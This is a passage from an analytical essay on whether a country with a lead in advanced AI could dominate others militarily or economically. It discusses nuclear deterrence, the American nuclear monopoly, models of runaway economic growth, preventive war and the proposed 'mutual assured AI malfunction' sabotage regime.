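Rivals would probably notice some of the leader's work, since a country cannot launch thousands of satellites or build a continental missile shield in secret. But the leader could also use AI to learn much more from intelligence it already collects, and rivals might never find out. Such secret improvements would be the most dangerous for rivals, although the leader would still be relying on an untested plan.

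Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that the defender might be unable to keep up even if it saw everything the attacker was doing. He thinks deterrence has lasted because an attacker has to spend far more than a defender, for example $10 million on an interceptor to stop the defender's $1 million missile. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper for the leader by automating design, testing and paperwork. The leader could then build defences faster than its rival could build weapons.

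A tenfold saving would not quite be enough for this, because it would only bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. To give the attacker a clear advantage, Pimpale supposes that interceptors fall to $100,000, a hundredfold saving. He also looks at the accounts of two American rocket companies, which spend 28–48% of their money on research and another 21–22% on administration and sales. If AI made all of that free, 31–51% of the cost would remain, a two- to threefold saving. Pimpale expects further savings in production and parts, and automated factories might add more. His argument could therefore hold, but only if AI cuts much more than the cost of engineers.

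A leader might also get its way without disarming anyone. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a strategy of many small demands, none of them worth a nuclear war. A country might lose influence over one neighbour, then another, then lose control of its own trade policy, and have little independence left after ten years. This strategy is difficult for the leader because nobody can predict which demand will be too much. A government might put up with a great deal and then react violently to a minor insult.

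These arguments suggest that a lead of a few months would not be enough to dominate a well-armed nuclear state in most cases. The main exception would be a breakthrough that stayed secret, required little construction and gave a leader enough confidence to act on it. A ten-year lead over a state with no advanced AI of its own is more worrying, because the defender's countermeasures could become obsolete one after another.

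### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The American nuclear monopoly, which lasted from July 1945 to August 1949, is a partial historical test of whether superior AI would bring military dominance. Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons are common, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw on them.

The American arsenal was small for most of this period. The Department of Energy's official figures (1993) are lower than those in Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*. The Soviet figures come from CNDP India's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*.

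| Year | United States, official | United States, Gartner | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 | 5 |

The U.S. government kept its stockpile figures for 1946 to 1961 secret until 1993, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*. Even the low numbers may overstate how many bombs were ready to use. In the spring of 1947 the United States probably had the parts for about seven bombs, none of them fully assembled.

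A month after the bombing of Hiroshima, American air planners asked for at least 123 bombs, and ideally 466. The arsenal did not pass 123 until 1949, the year the Soviet Union tested its own bomb, so for most of its nuclear monopoly the United States had less than its planners' minimum.

The American monopoly on atomic weapons probably helped to reassure Western Europe while the United States sent most of its soldiers home. But it did not stop the Soviet Union from tightening its control of Eastern Europe, and Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. That June, Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin, and the United States supplied the city by air instead of forcing its way through. The Soviet Union also rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy and went on building its bomb.

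The American lead in nuclear weapons kept growing after the United States lost its nuclear monopoly. In 1953, the United States had 1,436 weapons and the Soviet Union had 120, according to CNDP India's table. The United States still could not dictate Soviet policy. In *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, Preble and Ruiz (2026) reject the more general claim that a superior arsenal lets a state coerce its nuclear rivals.

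Some Americans wanted to use their country's nuclear advantage while it lasted. According to Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, senior officers were among those who called for a preventive war, but the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise. Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in 1953, objected to the number of people it would kill. "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets", he said. Winter-Levy writes that when only the United States had nuclear weapons, its leaders did not want another war or the reputation of an aggressor, and did not think the public would accept a surprise nuclear attack.

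The American case is weak evidence that a country with a monopoly on superintelligence would show the same restraint. The United States was short of both the means and the desire to rule the world, so nobody can tell from its behavior what a government would do if victory were quick, cheap and nearly bloodless.

Two differences suggest that AI could give its owner more power than the atomic bomb did. It took years to produce a few dozen bombs, whereas the owner of an AI system can run as many copies as its computers allow. AI might also do much of the work of policing and administration, which a bomb cannot do. On the other hand, the United States in 1945 had no nuclear-armed rivals and had by far the largest economy in the world. A country that built advanced AI first today would face nuclear-armed rivals, and its economy might be only the size of Sweden's.

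### Ability and will

Bostrom treats the ability to dominate the world as separate from the willingness to do it, but Pimpale's definition of a decisive strategic advantage requires a country to have both the power and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology. He reasons that a weapon nobody would use gives its owner no real advantage. For instance, a democracy could not plausibly use a disease that would kill most of humanity, though a terrorist group might.

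The combined definition helps predict what a particular government will do next year, but it works less well over longer periods because governments change. If Sweden could disarm every other country but its parliament refused to consider doing so, Sweden would have no decisive advantage under Pimpale's definition. After an election or a coup, it might gain one overnight without any change in its weapons. Other countries would have reason to fear Sweden's ability to disarm them even while they trusted its current government.

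A state may also benefit from an ability it never uses. If its rivals know what it can do, a threat may be enough, even an unspoken one. Pimpale contrasts this with abilities that work only while they are secret. A hidden way to disable an enemy's forces is useless as a threat, because the enemy would fix the weakness as soon as it heard about it. The state could benefit only by using it, so secret abilities may be more likely to lead to an attack.

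How large an AI lead a government would need before attacking depends partly on what it fears losing. One reply in the discussion under *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that a ruler who cares little about civilian deaths would accept a riskier attack than a government that must answer to voters. Such a ruler could therefore be dangerous with a smaller lead. But dictators usually want to stay alive and in power, and a nuclear war would threaten both.

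### Sweden and Russia compared

Sweden would start without nuclear weapons and with few soldiers and factories to turn new designs into military power. It might still build a much better army for its size. But even its nearest neighbours without nuclear weapons would be hard to coerce by force. Norway, Denmark and Finland belong to NATO, and an attack on them could bring in the United States, Britain and France. Many other non-nuclear countries also have a nuclear-armed ally.

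Software would be Sweden's most plausible route to something larger, since it needs no large army. Fearon's argument is especially strong here. He expects that a cyberattack on a country's nuclear command system would have only a temporary effect, so the attacker would then need to use physical force or overthrow the government. Sweden has little military force, and if the attack failed, it would have no nuclear weapons to deter a response. Its allies would be unlikely to protect a project meant to dominate them.

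With a superintelligent system's help, Sweden could probably build nuclear weapons too. A small arsenal would help deter invasion, as North Korea's does, but it would not let Sweden rule other countries. Sweden would need years of undisturbed construction to get further, and rivals might turn to sabotage or preventive war before it finished.

Russia would begin in a stronger position than Sweden. Its nuclear arsenal would discourage an invasion while it used its AI to develop new weapons. It also has a large army and several neighbours, such as Georgia and Ukraine, that have neither nuclear weapons nor a formal promise of protection from a nuclear power. Its war in Ukraine has shown how badly a nuclear power can struggle against a non-nuclear country, but AI that greatly improved its planning, drones and intelligence might change the result.

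Russia would face the same obstacles as any other country in a conflict with the United States or China. Its nuclear warheads would increase the damage it could do, but they would not help it find American submarines or test a disarming strike. Neither Sweden nor Russia could be confident of escaping retaliation merely because its AI was a few months ahead.

If another country built advanced AI first, Russia's nuclear warheads would protect it for a while. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers a future in which the United States and China have superintelligence and Russia has almost no AI industry. The paper predicts that Russia could still deter an invasion but would lose most of its other influence as the American and Chinese economies grew. It compares this to the Soviet Union, which collapsed without a military defeat, partly because it could not afford the arms race.

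## Whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world

A country could also come to dominate the others without threatening anyone. If its economy grew much faster than theirs for long enough, it would produce nearly everything in the world and could then afford any army it wanted. Tom Davidson makes this case in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay he describes as speculative and tentative. He sets aside the possibility that other countries would attack the leader to stop it, and looks only at the economics.

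A Swedish government that would never order a disarming strike might be quite happy to let Swedish companies grow.

### Growth that speeds up

Economic output has grown roughly exponentially in recent history, doubling about every 30 years. Countries that grow at the same exponential rate keep the same relative size. If the American economy is eight times as large as the British one today and both double every 30 years, it will still be eight times as large in a century.

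Davidson expects this to change once AGI can do physical work as well as mental work. A country cannot quickly turn its output into more workers today, because people take about twenty years to grow up. With AGI, it could spend its output on chips and robots, whose output would pay for more of both. That loop alone would raise the growth rate, but the rate might then stay constant. Growth would accelerate if some of the new AI workers also did research that made all the others more productive.

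Davidson illustrates accelerating growth with this equation:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k Y0 t)

Y0 is an economy's output at the start, t is the time since then, and k is a constant. The growth rate equals k times current output, so when an economy doubles in size, its growth rate doubles too. A large economy therefore grows faster than a small one from the start.

Suppose the world has two blocs that don't trade with each other or copy each other's technology. One starts with an output of 60 and the other with 40, and k is 0.01/60.

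| Period | Larger bloc | Smaller bloc | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 50 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 90 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 99 | 6,000 | about 118 | 98% |

The larger bloc grows at 1% per period at first and at 10% by period 90, when the smaller one is still growing at less than 2%. The smaller bloc follows the same path 50 periods later. If both had grown at a steady 1%, the larger would have reached about 161 by period 99 and the smaller about 107, and the larger bloc's share would still be 60%.

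The equation must fail before period 100, when it gives the larger bloc infinite output. Actual growth would slow before then, as the bloc ran short of energy or materials, or as machines reached the maximum speed at which they can build more machines. The larger bloc's final share depends on how much it grows before slowing. If it stopped growing in period 90, it would have 86% of world output, and the smaller bloc could then start to catch up.

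Davidson thinks output would eventually have to double every couple of years for one country to become nearly the whole world economy. He finds it plausible that the best possible technology would allow doubling in weeks, though he estimates that factories and machines would take about a year to double soon after AGI. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly. If they are right, a large economy has no growing advantage over a small one, and the argument fails at its first step.

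### Trade and foreign suppliers

Countries that trade share in each other's growth, so Davidson accepts that the size of a trading bloc matters more than the size of a country. The United States produces about 25% of the world's output. If it stopped trading while all other countries traded freely with each other, they would outgrow it. Under the same equation, with the larger bloc again starting at 1% growth per period, the American share would fall from 25% to about 0.5% by period 99. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else by itself.

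Davidson thinks the United States could pass half of world output through its lead in AI. Britain's share rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he says a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. That figure makes sense if the ratio of American output to everyone else's rises eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, which gives 73%. Multiplying the present American share by eight would give an impossible 200%. He adds that China might pass half if superintelligence required a huge industrial build-out, and that the United States and its allies together are already above half.

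Dependence on foreign suppliers is another obstacle, since no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and if the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows. Davidson replies that a leader might accept the loss. Suppose the United States has 60% of world output and a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. The American share would still be 60%, and the United States could go on to outgrow the rest. If its economy was doubling every year, it would recover the lost output in about 19 months. Other countries would know that the United States could outgrow them even without trade, so they might agree to a trade deal that still let it do so. The United States could also withdraw from trade gradually, so that its growth slowed but its output never fell.

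This reply works best if the break in trade hurts everyone equally. If only the leader's output fell to a third, its share would drop from 60% to 33%, making it the smaller bloc. It also could not recover by doubling its output if it lacked a part needed to make more chips or robots. A small country that makes such a part could bargain with a much larger one.

### Why diffusion is the hardest problem

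Davidson is most uncertain about diffusion, the spread of technology from its originator to others. Followers can copy the leader's discoveries, which is usually easier than making them. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods of the twentieth century, partly because they could adopt existing technology. More recently, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. Davidson thinks OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph showing how performance rose as the model used more computation to answer.

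In the example with two blocs, the larger one grows faster because each bloc's growth depends only on its own output. If each could use the other's discoveries immediately, the growth of both might depend on their combined output instead. Growth would still accelerate, but equally for both, and the split would stay at 60 to 40.

The leading country's own companies would make it hard to keep discoveries at home. American AI companies might have an enormous supply of mental labour, but most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States. In an example from Forethought, American AI systems show German workers how to build better robots with the machines they already have. If several American companies compete for the contract, the German manufacturer might keep most of the profit. The new robots would be in Germany, where they could build the next generation. If the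 US government banned such deals, American companies would lose a lot of revenue, and German customers might turn to Chinese suppliers. Davidson therefore expects most manufacturing after AGI to happen outside the United States, even if the United States has a big lead in AI.

Copying takes time, however. If American technology is advancing a hundred times faster than technology does now, German engineers who take apart an American robot and work at human speed will not finish their copy before the robot is obsolete. They could work much faster with AI of their own, or if an American company rented them a system almost as good as its best. Diffusion is therefore a strong objection when several companies compete to sell advanced AI, but a much weaker one if a single project keeps its best system to itself and instructs the systems it sells not to help customers copy its technology.

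Davidson concludes that the leading AI country, which he assumes is the United States or China, probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop the technology from spreading. He is unsure whether any country would make that effort. Excluding other democracies would make Americans poorer in the short term and offend many of them. He thinks it most likely that the United States and its allies would extend their current controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized control of the American state might also make the effort.

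### The danger of setting a precedent

Members of a bloc that excludes everyone else could later be excluded themselves. Suppose 100 people each control 1% of the economy, and 51 of them agree to trade only with each other. Once they have left the other 49 far behind, 26 of the 51 could exclude the remaining 25 in the same way, and so on. People who see this coming might refuse to join the first bloc.

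Davidson answers that some people would take the risk, as people who stage coups do, and that AI might help the members make promises they could not break. He finds two other answers more convincing. A shared ideology might hold the bloc together, and if the winner is a single country, its government can stop half of the economy from breaking away.

The answer about government is strong, but a shared ideology may not be enough to hold an alliance together. Countries that unite against authoritarian rivals lose part of their reason to stay united once those rivals no longer matter. Sweden could join an American-led bloc, help it outgrow Russia and China, and then find that the Americans no longer needed Swedish exports.

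### Resources in space

Even a very large economic lead might be temporary, because other countries could catch up once the leader reached the limits of technology and stopped growing. In a separate argument about unclaimed resources, Davidson explains how the leader might prevent this.

Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country could collect all of it, Davidson suggests, output might rise by a factor of a billion, provided raw materials did not run short. The effect on the balance of power depends on how countries divide the new resources:

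- If each country takes resources in proportion to its economy, nobody's share changes, but the shares become much harder to change later. A country with 90% of world output would have 90% of the solar system's resources, and would keep them even after others had matched its technology.
- If the first country to arrive can take nearly everything, a country with 60% of world output might end up with more than 99%.

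Davidson thinks the second case is plausible but does not try to settle the matter. Other countries would have good reason to resist if they saw that the leader was about to gain permanent control over them, so the economic route to dominance would look much less peaceful at this stage. The leader might need to convince them that it would respect their independence. It would also face a legal objection, since the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from appropriating outer space.

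### When a lead grows and when it fades

In Davidson's equation, the larger economy wins unless something interferes. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, instead examines when a lead in AGI would grow and when it would fade. Sytsma defines a "decisive economic advantage" as a lead that keeps growing by itself until the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance.

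His model tracks the gaps between two economies, a leader and a follower, in how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have. These gaps can reinforce each other. Better AI encourages wider use, wider use produces experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. But the follower also copies the leader's technology, and the leader runs out of new places to use AI.

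In the simplest case hardware is plentiful, and both the quality gap and the usage gap would shrink if left alone. Let *a* and *b* be the yearly rates at which they shrink. Let *β* be the effect of wider use on quality, and *ρ* the effect of better quality on use. The lead grows if

*β* × *ρ* > *a* × *b*

Sytsma's scenarios include both outcomes. In one, both gaps shrink at a rate of 0.25 a year, *β* is 0.05 and *ρ* is 0.1. The left side is 0.005 and the right side is 0.0625, so the lead fades. In another, the gaps shrink at 0.2 a year, but *β* and *ρ* are both 0.9. The left side is 0.81 and the right side is 0.04, so the lead grows even though AI does not improve itself. Nobody knows the true values of *β* and *ρ*, and Sytsma says no historical evidence exists for estimating them.

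He therefore ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges, and gave the leader a head start of 3 to 24 months. The lead faded in about a fifth of them. In about half, the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the rest, the lead could grow but only slowly, and after 20 years the leader was on average about 30% richer.

These proportions are not probabilities, because they depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose. One value he drew at random determines whether better AI speeds up its own improvement, and about five-eighths of the range he allowed for that value produces an intelligence explosion. Runs with an explosion account for 96% of the hundredfold gaps. About 1,500 runs would have had no explosion, and only 82 of those, or roughly 5%, produced a hundredfold gap. In nearly all of those 82, the leader pulled ahead by spending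 its extra income on hardware.

The lead faded in close to a fifth of cases, whether the head start was 3 months or 24. But a longer head start made extreme gaps more common. When investment could adjust quickly, their share rose from 46% to 62%.

The cause of the gap also affected whether the follower could stop it. Sytsma tested a package of restrictions on the leader's technology and hardware that began once the leader was five times as rich as the follower. At medium strength, the package prevented a hundredfold gap in 68% of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 6% of cases with one.

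Sytsma assumes that AGI can replace human labour completely and that its owners can keep control of it. He leaves open whether a decisive economic advantage would bring military or political dominance.

### Inventing a technology and using it widely

History suggests that the country that invents a technology may not be the one that gains most from it. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues this in ECIPE's *How Embracing New Technologies Defines Great Powers*, an interview about his book on past industrial revolutions. He found that economic leadership went to the country that spread a general-purpose technology most widely through its own economy. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity, are ones that nearly every industry can use. According to the usual account, a country instead becomes the leading economy by making the great inventions and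 dominating a new industry, as Britain did with cotton textiles.

For Britain, he emphasises iron machinery. He thinks the country's many competent engineers mattered more than famous inventors such as James Watt, because ordinary engineers could put the machinery to use in many industries. He rejects cheap coal as the decisive factor, since the Netherlands also had it by then.

Germany and the United States are a clearer test. Between 1870 and 1913, Germany dominated chemicals, the world's most scientific industry, and the best American students went to German universities. But American institutions such as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made chemical engineering a standard discipline, and graduates applied it in industries from oil refining to food preservation. The United States overtook Britain in productivity, but Germany never did.

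A new technology can take a long time to come into widespread use. Electricity took about four decades to produce large productivity gains in the United States. Factory owners first used electric motors to drive groups of machines, much as they had used steam engines. The big gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged their factories to suit. Ding dates the current wave of AI to 2012 and does not expect it to have a huge effect on productivity in any country before 2030.

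If AI follows this pattern, a Swedish laboratory could invent the most important technology in history and Germany or the United States could still gain more from it than Sweden. But unlike the technologies in Ding's examples, a superintelligent system could teach people how to use it. It could write the training manual, redesign the factory and operate the robots, which might shorten adoption from four decades to a few years. Laws, existing buildings and people who profit from the old arrangements would still slow adoption. Ding's examples also show how a country can become the most productive in the world, which is a much smaller achievement than outgrowing all the others combined.

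### How far Sweden and Russia are from half

In 2025, Sweden's output was about $662 billion, according to Statistics Times' *GDP of Sweden* (2026), and the IMF (2025) projected world output of about $117 trillion. For 2026, *World's largest economies in 2026 ranked by GDP* (Коваленко) puts Russia's output at about $2.5 trillion and world output at $123.6 trillion. All these figures use market exchange rates.

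| | Sweden | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Share of world output | 0.57% | 2.0% |
| Increase in share needed to reach half | 88 times | 25 times |
| Share after an eightfold rise like Britain's | 4.6% | 16% |
| Growth needed relative to the rest of the world | 174 times | 48 times |

The last row is larger than the second because a country with half of world output has to match all the others combined. Sweden would need more than seven doublings to do this even if no other country grew. If its economy doubled every year while the rest of the world grew by 3% a year, Sweden would need nearly eight years to reach half. Russia would need nearly six at the same rate. After six months, Sweden's share would have risen only from 0.57% to about 0.8%.

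Much faster growth would change the result. Davidson considers a company that starts with $1 trillion in factories and machines and doubles them every month. After nine months it would have $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. He first said he would bet against growth this fast immediately after AGI, but later added that it was more plausible after a software intelligence explosion. If Sweden had enough energy and materials to double its output every month, it could reach half of world output in less than eight months.

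Population also makes a large difference, because the gaps in Sytsma's simulations are in income per person. If the average Swede became 100 times as rich as the average person elsewhere, Sweden would produce only about 12% of the world's output. With the same lead per person, Russia would produce nearly two-thirds.

Allies could help either country reach half of world output, but then the alliance, rather than the country alone, would have outgrown the rest of the world. Sweden is one of the smaller members of the group of American allies that already produces more than half of world output. Russia and China together produce about 19%, far short of half.

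Sweden would also need far more metal, energy and factory space than it has, and much of this would be in other countries. Swedish companies could buy foreign mines and factories, but foreign governments could tax or seize them. Unless growth was extremely fast, those governments would have years to notice Sweden's rise and respond.

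## Whether rivals would strike first

If one country pulled ahead in AI, other governments could attack it while they were still strong enough to do so. This would be preventive action, meaning force or sabotage used to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. It might keep any one country from dominating the world, but it could also start a war between nuclear powers over an unfinished AI system.

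### Why a rising state cannot promise to be generous

War is wasteful, so two governments that could foresee the result would do better to agree to it without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon gives two main reasons why rational governments sometimes fight anyway. Thirty years later, he wrote a chapter on AI and nuclear deterrence.

One reason rivals might go to war is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and may want to hide or exaggerate them. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, Japan's leaders understood both armies much better than Russia's leaders did. Japan could not prove its strength without revealing how it planned to win, and Russia's leaders refused to compromise with a country they thought would never dare to attack. AI could make such mistakes more likely. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to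 war*, an essay that applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence, points out that satellites can show how large a data centre is but not which algorithms it runs.

The other reason is a commitment problem. Two states may know of a deal that both prefer to war but fail to reach it because one of them will later have a reason to break it, and no world court or police force can enforce it. A rising state can promise to be generous once it is strong, but by then it will be able to demand more, and the weaker state will have to accept.

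According to Fearon, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion or think the rising state is unusually greedy. In his model, both governments understand each other's aims perfectly and would like to avoid the losses of war. The commitment problem could therefore arise with a Swedish lead as well as a Russian one. Other governments might trust the Swedish prime minister completely and still worry about what Sweden would ask for once they could no longer refuse.

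In Fearon's main historical example, German leaders were willing to risk a huge war in 1914 partly because they feared the growth of the Russian army. A stronger Russia might never have attacked Germany or Austria-Hungary, but it could have pushed much harder for what it wanted in the Balkans. Russian leaders might have liked to promise restraint, but the promise would have been pointless because nobody could have enforced it. Fearon doesn't claim that this fear caused the war by itself. The Germans seem to have hoped that Russia would back down, and their fear of decline made them more willing to gamble that it would.

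Commitment problems are especially hard to solve when the thing in dispute is a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands near Leningrad, largely because the Finns thought Stalin would use them to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Computing capacity is also a source of power, so a country that gave up its best chips to calm a rival would be weaker when the rival made its next demand. Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism behind these disputes as behind preventive wars and surprise attacks.

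### An illustrative calculation

This calculation illustrates a simplified version of Fearon's argument with invented numbers. In each period, two states divide something worth 1 in total, such as trade or influence over their neighbours, and *N* more periods follow the present one. The declining state loses *c* in any war, even one it wins, and the winner takes everything from then on. The declining state's chance of winning is *p* now and falls to *q* later.

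If the declining state attacks now, it can expect

(1 + *N*)*p* − *c*

If it waits, it can expect at most

1 + max(0, *Nq* − *c*)

The 1 is the best offer the rising state can make today, which is everything. Later, the rising state has no reason to leave its rival more than the rival could get by fighting. That amount is *Nq* − *c*, or nothing if fighting would not be worth the cost.

Suppose *p* is 0.3, *q* is 0 and *N* is 10, so waiting is worth 1. If war costs 1, an attack is worth 2.3, so the declining state attacks even though it will probably lose. If war costs 5, an attack is worth −1.7, so it waits.

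The longer the rising state's dominance would last, the higher the cost the declining state will accept to prevent it:

| Later periods (*N*) | An attack is better than waiting if war costs less than |
|---|---|
| 2 | no cost is low enough |
| 10 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 29.3 |
| 1,000 | 299.3 |

Permanent dominance therefore gives rivals a much stronger motive to attack than a temporary lead does. Nuclear weapons weaken that motive by making war more destructive. If each period is a year and the losses from a nuclear war would equal 50 years of the stakes, an attack makes sense only for a government that gives full weight to at least the next 170 years. Few governments plan that far ahead, though one that expected its country to lose its independence forever might come closer.

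The size of the decline matters too. If war costs 1 and the declining state's chance of winning would fall only from 30% to 25%, waiting is worth up to 2.5, more than the 2.3 it can expect from attacking.

Fearon's own model has no last period. Instead, states care somewhat less about each period than about the one before it. The declining state attacks if

δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, and δ is the value of the next period relative to this one. If δ is 0.9 and *c* is 1, a rise from 50% to 80% leads to an attack (0.22 > 0.01), but a rise from 50% to 55% does not (−0.005 < 0.01). The formula assumes the declining state still keeps a small share after the shift. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could take everything, so the simplified version sets the declining state's later payoff at zero.

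Both versions also assume that the rising state will take all it can. If the declining state expects some generosity, it has less reason to attack. In the example where war costs 1, waiting becomes as good as attacking once the declining state expects to receive 13% of what is at stake in the later periods. An even chance of receiving 26% would have the same effect. As the number of later periods grows, the share the declining state needs rises towards 30%, its present chance of winning. A reputation for generosity could therefore prevent a war, provided rivals expected the rising state to remain generous.

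A rising state can also give away some of its new strength. European great powers used to expect a state that gained territory to let its rivals make gains as well, which Fearon interprets as a way to avoid preventive wars. A first builder could share its AI for the same reason, but it would have to do so while its rivals could still punish it for cheating. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* suggests building an AI that refuses to help its own country overpower others. Rivals would need a way to check that the AI would refuse and that its owners had not kept a second version that would obey.

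### Mutual assured AI malfunction

A full-scale war is the most expensive kind of preventive action. Hackers could delay a rival's project at far lower cost by ruining a training run, which makes an attack more attractive in the calculation above. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues base a proposal on this idea, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, states sabotage any rival's bid for sole control of superintelligence. A state that expects sabotage to defeat its own bid has less reason to make one.

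States could respond to a threatening project in steps:

1. Spies find out what the rival is building and where.
2. Hackers or insiders damage the project in secret, for example by tampering with the training data so that the finished system performs badly.
3. Hackers openly attack the power supply or cooling of the data centres.
4. Armed forces destroy the data centres.
5. The state threatens or attacks targets that have nothing to do with AI.

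Hendrycks and colleagues think states would probably not need to bomb anything, because the earlier steps would be enough.

MAIM can work only if rivals fear sole control of superintelligence enough to take serious risks to prevent it. They must also notice the project in time and be able to damage it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that rivals could do both. The best AI systems need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Most laboratories have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. A developer could protect itself against all this, but doing so would take time and money that it needed for the race.

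Under MAIM, a state acts before its rival has finished building the dangerous system, rather than relying on retaliation as nuclear deterrence does. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. They see MAIM as a way to get through some dangerous years until states can move to a more stable arrangement.

To keep the system working, governments would also need to tell each other which kinds of AI development they would not tolerate and how they would respond. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid fortifying the sites. Inspectors, perhaps helped by AI, would check that data centres were serving ordinary customers and not being used to build a superintelligence.

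### Whether states could see enough to act

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that states would often misread each other's progress. Spies can count chips and data centres fairly well, but they may miss a better algorithm. In January 2025 DeepSeek surprised American officials with its R1 model, which cost much less to develop than leading American systems.

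He describes two kinds of mistake. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service, mistake this for an attempt to build superintelligence, and attack. Or it might overlook a new design and do nothing until China had won. Governments that feared the second mistake would be tempted to act on weak evidence. Their rivals would know this and might decide to attack first.

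According to Fearon, no peaceful deal can hold if attacking rather than defending raises a state's chance of winning by more than both sides' combined costs of war, measured as a share of the stakes. He found no leaders who reasoned this way, even in 1914. He thinks it more likely that a smaller advantage from striking first makes other disputes harder to settle. An AI race could be dangerous in this milder way even if nobody thought attacking first would guarantee victory.

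Spying creates another difficulty because an agent who can report on a rival's system may also be able to steal it. A government that caught such an agent could not be sure whether the agent had come to report on its system or to steal it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that MAIM reduces the danger by adding inspections and regular talks. This is a good answer to the charge that MAIM creates the problem, but a weaker one to the charge that MAIM would fail, because a state cannot sabotage a project it has not noticed.

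AI development would be harder to monitor if developers no longer needed a few enormous data centres. Arnold expects many laboratories, some with several sites each, to share the work, so intelligence agencies would have far more places to watch. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that AI-assisted inspection could help once development became less centralised. Arnold objects that the inspection tools do not exist yet and may arrive too late. Hendrycks and Khoja do not answer him directly. Their argument about huge, hot buildings supports their case for now, but it would no longer apply if many ordinary-looking buildings could do the same work.

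### Where to draw the line

Deterrence also requires the other side to know roughly what will provoke an attack. Several critics say MAIM lacks clear red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it has one, an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research with no human involvement. They think sabotage is clearly justified if a rival has a huge fleet of AI systems designing their own successors.

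David Abecassis, one of the critics they answer, argues that such a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could react. They reply that most projections range from months to years, and that inspections could help states enforce earlier limits. Even with plenty of time, the line might be hard to apply. If a laboratory had AI do nearly all its research while a few employees approved each step, its government could truthfully say that the research was not fully autonomous.

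Hendrycks and Khoja also defend some vagueness. American generals have said that the United States might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, without saying how destructive it would have to be. So far, nobody has brought down the American power grid. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because everybody would notice a national blackout, while a training run looks much the same from outside whether it produces a better translation program or a superintelligence.

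### Whether the threat would deter anyone

Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND argue that the threat of sabotage might not make a state stop its project. A state whose project is sabotaged loses no more than if it had given the project up, and the sabotage might fail. If sabotage works 80% of the time, continuing gives the state a 20% chance of superintelligence, compared with none if it stops.

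Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM could be useful even against a determined state. Such a state would have to spend money on defences and might choose slower, less threatening methods. If it ignored repeated warnings, other states would also learn that it was seeking dominance. They add that rivals could then consider harsher measures, and they doubt that any state would press on if it expected all this. Their argument depends largely on the threat of wider conflict, without which MAIM would delay a determined state more reliably than it would deter one.

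*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, also compares MAIM unfavourably with nuclear deterrence. According to Hendrycks and Khoja's reply, Wildeford and Delaney question whether retaliation would be reliable and whether a victim could tell who had attacked it. The reply is persuasive on the second point, since a ruined training run slows the leader down even if nobody knows who ruined it. Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that governments would have the foresight to act. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks. That makes minor sabotage quite likely, but governments would need much more conviction to bomb another country's data centres.

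### A trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma

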